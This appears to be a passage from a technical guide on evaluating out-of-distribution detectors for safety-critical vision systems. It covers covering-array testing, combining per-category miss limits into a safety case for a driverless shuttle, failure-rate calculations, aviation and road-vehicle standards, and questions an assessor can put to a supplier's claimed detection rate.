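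The first limit depends on how the program rotates the image. If it copies each pixel from the nearest position in the original, the image changes in jumps, and no finite L exists. Blending neighbouring pixels avoids these jumps, apart from small ones caused by rounding, whose size the tester has to add to the margin.

If the tester estimates L from samples instead, as Vood does, the grid can be used to partly check the estimate. In the example, neighbouring angles are 0.9 degrees apart, so their scores can't differ by more than 0.018 if the estimate is right. A larger difference would prove that the estimate is too small, but finding none doesn't prove that it is large enough.

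If a network was trained to have tight bounds, the tester can use interval bound propagation instead of L. For each step of the grid, the tester starts the propagation from the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes within that step.

No limit on change is necessary if the number of settings is finite and small enough to test them all.

### Covering every pair of settings

Suppose the tester describes selfies by ten factors, such as distance, head angle and brightness, and gives each factor three levels. There are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. A covering array is a much shorter list of tests that includes every combination of levels for every *pair* of factors. Two factors with three levels have nine combinations, so at least nine tests are necessary. For ten factors, 15 tests are enough. Here each digit is the level of one factor, and the factors are in four groups:

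| Test | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 111 | 222 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 111 | 333 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 222 | 111 | 22 | 33 |
| 5 | 222 | 222 | 33 | 11 |
| 6 | 222 | 333 | 11 | 22 |
| 7 | 333 | 111 | 33 | 22 |
| 8 | 333 | 222 | 11 | 33 |
| 9 | 333 | 333 | 22 | 11 |
| 10 | 123 | 123 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 | 132 | 132 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 213 | 213 | 21 | 21 |
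| 13 | 231 | 231 | 23 | 23 |
| 14 | 312 | 312 | 31 | 31 |
| 15 | 321 | 321 | 32 | 32 |

For two factors in different groups, the first nine tests include all nine combinations of levels. For two factors in the same group, the first nine tests include the three combinations with equal levels, and the last six tests include the six with unequal levels. The 15 tests therefore cover every pair of levels while using about 0.025% of the 59,049 combinations of all the factors.

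If the detector flags all 15 selfies, no pair of levels is enough to cause a miss. To conclude that it flags all 59,049, the tester must assume that the levels of one or two factors are enough to cause any miss, whatever the other factors are. That assumption can be reasonable for ordinary software, where a fault is often in code that runs only when two conditions hold. It is harder to justify for a neural network, which combines all its inputs at once. Any three factors have 27 combinations of levels, so 15 tests leave out at least 12.

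The assumption can fail even if the factors affect the score independently. Suppose the score starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.06 for each factor at level 3, with an alarm threshold of 0.50. The lowest score in the table is 0.53, for test 3, which has seven factors at level 3, so all 15 selfies raise an alarm. But the detector misses the 201 combinations with eight or more factors at level 3.

If a computer can render and score 1,000 selfies per second, testing all 59,049 combinations takes a minute and the array is unnecessary. An array saves more work when somebody has to stage and photograph each scene, or when there are many more factors. Twenty factors at three levels each produce about 3.5 billion combinations.

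The array can also provide starting points for a search if the tester records the scores as well as the alarms. In the example, test 3 has the lowest score, and moving any one of its three remaining factors to level 3 produces a miss.

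## Combining the evidence into a safety argument

A supplier who uses several of these methods has partial results, such as a proof for blocked cameras, a sampled miss rate for a list of unfamiliar objects, and a record of unsuccessful attacks. An assessor has to work out from these how often the detector will miss an outlier in use and how dangerous those misses could be. Safety engineers present this reasoning in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments.

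### Adding up the misses

Suppose the detector monitors the camera of a driverless shuttle bus. The assessor sorts the outliers that the shuttle could meet into k categories. Category i makes up a share w_i of all outliers, and the supplier has shown that the detector misses at most a share m_i of them. A share u of the outliers fits no category. If M_i is the true miss rate in category i and M_u is the true miss rate for the uncatalogued outliers, then

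overall miss rate = w₁M₁ + … + w_kM_k + uM_u.

Each M_i is at most m_i. Nobody has tested the uncatalogued outliers, so M_u could be as high as 100%, which gives

overall miss rate ≤ w₁m₁ + … + w_km_k + u.

With assumed figures for the shuttle, the limit is 8.2%:

| Category | Share of outliers | Miss rate at most | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Catalogued objects | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
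| Unknown | 5% | 100% (no evidence) | 5.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.2% |

The supplier can therefore claim a detection rate of 91.8%, not 95%. Unknown outliers are only one in 20 of all outliers, but they account for 61% of the limit on the miss rate. Catching every sensor fault would lower that limit only to 7.5%, and catching every catalogued object as well would lower it to 5%.

The miss limits can come from different methods. If a proof shows that the detector flags every member of a category, such as all images with no pixel value above 0.1, that category's limit is zero. A limit based on a sample holds only if the sample was drawn at random from the category as it occurs in use. If the supplier sampled mostly dusty lenses and the shuttle meets mostly wet ones, the 1% doesn't apply. Failed attacks don't lower any of the limits.

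If the 1% and 10% bounds each come from a sample at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10%, so the 8.2% bound holds with only 90% confidence. The supplier can restore 95% by testing each category at 97.5%. With no misses allowed, this raises the number of test outliers required from 299 to 368 for sensor faults and from 29 to 36 for objects.

All the limits must also apply to the same detector at the same threshold. An assessor can't add a limit proved for a smoothed detector to one measured on the original. The supplier could run both detectors and raise an alarm whenever either one does. Each category then gets the lower of the two miss limits, but if each detector has a false alarm rate of 5%, the pair's rate can be up to 10%.

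### When the shares are wrong

The shares are usually harder to establish than the miss limits, and the result is most sensitive to the unknown share:

| Sensor faults | Catalogued objects | Unknown | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 10.0% |
| 65% | 25% | 10% | 13.2% |
| 55% | 25% | 20% | 23.1% |

Moving 20% of the outliers from sensor faults to catalogued objects raises the limit by less than two percentage points, while moving only 5% from sensor faults to unknown outliers raises it by about five. If the assessor has misclassified up to 10% of the outliers, the limit could be as high as 18.1%, the worst case being that all of these are unknown outliers counted as sensor faults.

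A supplier who isn't sure of the shares can state ranges instead. The assessor gives the unknown outliers the largest share the ranges allow, then does the same for the category with the next highest miss limit. For example, if sensor faults make up at least 60% of outliers and unknown outliers at most 10%, the limit is 0.6% + 3% + 10%, or 13.6%.

Estimating the shares from the detector's own alarms can make the limit too low. Suppose the shuttles meet 1,000 outliers in the proportions first assumed, and the detector catches 99% of the sensor faults, 90% of the catalogued objects and 20% of the unknown outliers. The alarm log contains 693 sensor faults, 225 catalogued objects and only 10 unknown outliers. Unknown outliers make up 1.1% of the log, and the formula gives a limit of 4.2% when it uses the log's shares. But the detector missed 72 of the 1,000 outliers, or 7.2%. To avoid this error,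 someone has to inspect a random sample of everything the camera recorded, including images that raised no alarm.

Under its assumptions, Liu and colleagues' method for unlabelled mixtures does not need categories, because it limits misses over all the outliers in the mixture, including unknown ones.

### From a missed outlier to a dangerous failure

How much risk an 8.2% miss rate creates depends on the rest of the system. For the shuttle, a dangerous failure happens when it meets an outlier, the detector misses it, the shuttle starts to do something dangerous as a result, and no other safeguard intervenes. The rate of such failures is

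outliers per hour × miss rate × chance that a miss leads to a dangerous action × chance that the other safeguards fail.

Suppose the shuttle meets one outlier every ten hours, 1% of misses lead to a dangerous action, and a radar system fails to prevent 10% of those actions. The limit on the failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.082 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is one failure in about 120,000 hours.

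Each factor in this product must be conditional on the ones before it. The assessor therefore needs the chance of a dangerous action for outliers that the detector misses, which can differ from the average over all outliers. Suppose the chance is 0.5% for a sensor fault, 0.6% for a catalogued object and 10% for an unknown outlier. The average over all outliers is still 1%. But unknown outliers are the most dangerous, and there is no limit on how often the detector misses them, so the limit on the failure rate rises to 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than six times its previous value.

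The radar raises a similar problem. If it fails on 10% of outliers, independently of the detector's misses, both fail on at most 0.82% of outliers. But heavy snow, for instance, could affect both. Without independence, the radar might fail on every outlier the detector misses, so both could fail on 8.2%. The assessor would then have to leave the radar out of the calculation, and the limit in the first example would be ten times as high.

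The detector may also fail together with the classifier it monitors. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which use the monitored network's own features or outputs, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms. The energy score is a filter, so if an unfamiliar object produces the features of an empty road, the classifier reports an empty road and the energy score gives no alarm. A wrapper is less dependent on the classifier, but training both on the same images can still give them a shared weakness.

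### What a miss or an alarm does to the system

A classifier can still be right about an outlier that the detector misses. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, tested five standard classifiers, without retraining, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs altered in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked patches, each at ten strengths. The effect varied with the classifier and the kind of damage, but accuracy often fell gradually. Many small blocked patches did more harm than one large patch covering about the same area.

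This is evidence that a classifier can often cope with mild sensor faults that the detector misses. It is little evidence of how a classifier handles unfamiliar objects, because every photograph showed something from a category the classifiers had learned. A classifier can't correctly name an object that isn't in any of its categories, although the shuttle may still be safe if it brakes for anything in its way.

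Ordinary inputs can cause dangerous failures too. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "in-distribution" as if it meant "safe". A perfect outlier detector wouldn't flag an ordinary traffic sign that the network had failed to learn, so the safety case needs separate evidence about errors on ordinary inputs.

An alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. Lohn points out that a driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger has to swerve or continue, whether or not the input is an outlier. He concludes that detection becomes less valuable as vehicles become more automated.

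Suppose the shuttle stops at every alarm, and one stop in 1,000 is dangerous, for example because another vehicle is close behind. At a detection rate of 91.8%, stops for real outliers cause about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. This is 11 times the limit for missed outliers in the first example, so the supplier would reduce the risk more by making the stops safer than by improving the detector.

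False alarms add to this. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Hodge and colleagues consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUC for safety-critical uses, but warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. The supplier might therefore stop the shuttle only after several alarms in a row. The assessor would then need the miss rate of that rule for a whole encounter with an outlier. Multiplying the miss rates for single images would be wrong, because consecutive images of the same object tend to get similar scores.

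### Working back from a safety target

The assessor can also start from a tolerable failure rate and calculate the highest miss rate it allows. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. If the other three factors are as in the first example, the detector may miss at most 0.01% of outliers. The unknown outliers alone contribute 5%, which is 500 times that maximum.

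More tests on sensor faults and catalogued objects can't close that gap, but evidence about the unknown outliers would help. The supplier could also limit the shuttle to routes with fewer outliers, slow it down so that fewer misses are dangerous, or add a safeguard shown to fail independently. Lohn describes similar measures, such as keeping an autonomous vehicle to sunny, dry places.

He also lists approximate hourly failure rates for the safety levels that several industries use. In ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the strictest level, D, allows 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and the least strict, A, allows 10⁻⁶. The shuttle's rate of 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ would be about eight times the limit even for level A. Two components rated B can together meet level D, but only if they are sufficiently independent.

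Engineers choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. For a common situation that could kill someone, the level is D if the driver can hardly control it and B if control is simple. A detector that gives an attentive driver enough warning can therefore lower the level a component has to meet, but it might not do so in a shuttle without a driver.

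Lohn warns against treating the levels simply as tolerable failure rates. Some standards avoid such rates for software. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, cautions that the likelihood of a software error can't be quantified in the same way as that of a random hardware failure. A low calculated failure rate is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to show that a system complies with a standard.

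If a system has no safe fallback, Lohn thinks certifiers must estimate how well it performs on outliers, not only how often it detects them. He suggests a new kind of safety level, in which certifiers would grade outliers from near to very far, estimate how often each grade occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This scheme has the same structure as the decomposition into categories and also depends on estimates of how often each kind of outlier occurs.

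### What safety researchers and regulators ask for

Hodge and colleagues recommend stating requirements for a detector as measurable targets, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Developers should derive these targets from the hazards of the whole system. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be unsafe, because the remaining 1% can cause serious hazards. In their October 2025 review, they call for a standard that defines how to measure and verify OOD detection in autonomous systems, which suggests no existing standard had settled this.

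Aviation regulators have published more specific guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and calls for monitoring of two things during operation: whether the input conditions stay within acceptable limits, and whether the system's confidence in its output is at the expected level. Two of its objectives concern what happens next:

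- Objective EXP-18 says that users' training and instructions should include "procedures for handling possible outputs" of this monitoring.
- Objective EXP-19 says that users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can take corrective action in time.

Neither objective sets a numerical detection rate, and both assume that a user is there to respond. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third version of the guidance and took comments on it until 12 August. This version would extend the guidance to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. Lohn's objection about the sleeping passenger is most relevant to these systems.

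EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), as part of a rulemaking task based on the second version of the guidance. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. It suggested that authorities ask what the system's operating limits are, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will notice changes in the data after deployment. The paper doesn't give a detection rate either.

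Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have studied what this guidance means in practice. They say in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) that developers must demonstrate complete coverage of the operating domain, with no critical gaps. That requirement concerns conditions inside the domain, so meeting it wouldn't show that a detector flags inputs from outside.

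Torens and Gupta (2025) list parameters that can define the domain, including altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted area. They read the certification guidance as requiring developers to monitor these conditions and check whether they match the training distribution. A monitor can check an altitude limit with a simple comparison and will catch every violation if the altimeter is right. But an unfamiliar object can appear in good light at a permitted altitude, so these checks don't replace a detector that examines the image. *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, includes OOD detection in its chapter on safety assessment.

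Assessors will also encounter ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, UL 4600 on safety cases for autonomous products, and joint work by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE on machine learning in aviation. If a supplier cites one of these documents to justify a detection rate, the assessor should ask which edition and clause set that rate, and whether the edition is final or a draft.

### Questions to ask about a claimed rate

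An assessor who receives a claim such as "the detector catches 95% of outliers" can ask the following questions:

1. **What is the 95% a percentage of?** If the figure comes from a "95% true positive rate", it may be the share of *ordinary* inputs that pass without an alarm.

2. **Which detector, threshold and false alarm rate does it refer to?** The same score can perform very differently with different network weights. The supplier should be able to show that the tested version is the one in the product, including its hardware and arithmetic.

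3. **How did the supplier choose the test outliers?** If they came from a web search or an existing benchmark, the confidence interval doesn't account for the way somebody selected them, however many there are.

4. **Could the network have seen the test outliers before?** Hodge and colleagues warn that the huge datasets used to train foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, may already contain the supposedly unfamiliar objects. The measured rate may then be too high for objects that are new to the network.

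5. **How many detectors did the supplier try?** The best of many results could easily be luck. A test on fresh outliers, with the detector and threshold fixed in advance, would avoid this.

6. **What happened to the unknown outliers?** Leaving them out of the shuttle example and rescaling the other shares would raise the claimed detection rate from 91.8% to 96.6%. The supplier should also explain how it estimated the unknown share without relying on the detector's alarms.

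7. **If the claim rests on a proof, which inputs does the proof cover?** A proof about tiny changes to known outliers doesn't cover a new object. The assessor should also ask whether a second verifier has reproduced the result.

8. **Why should the other safeguards work when the detector fails?** Separate failure rates for a camera and a radar don't show how often both fail on the same outlier. The supplier needs tests in which the detector has missed the outlier, or a sound reason to expect independence.

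9. **How soon does the alarm come, and what does the system do then?** Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case. If the alarm comes too late for the shuttle to stop, it's no better than a miss.

10. **What would make the claim out of date?** A new camera, a retrained network or a different route can change the miss rates, the shares or both. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads that someone imports to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout are different. The supplier should name the changes that require a new test, and say who will watch for them and who can take the system out of service.
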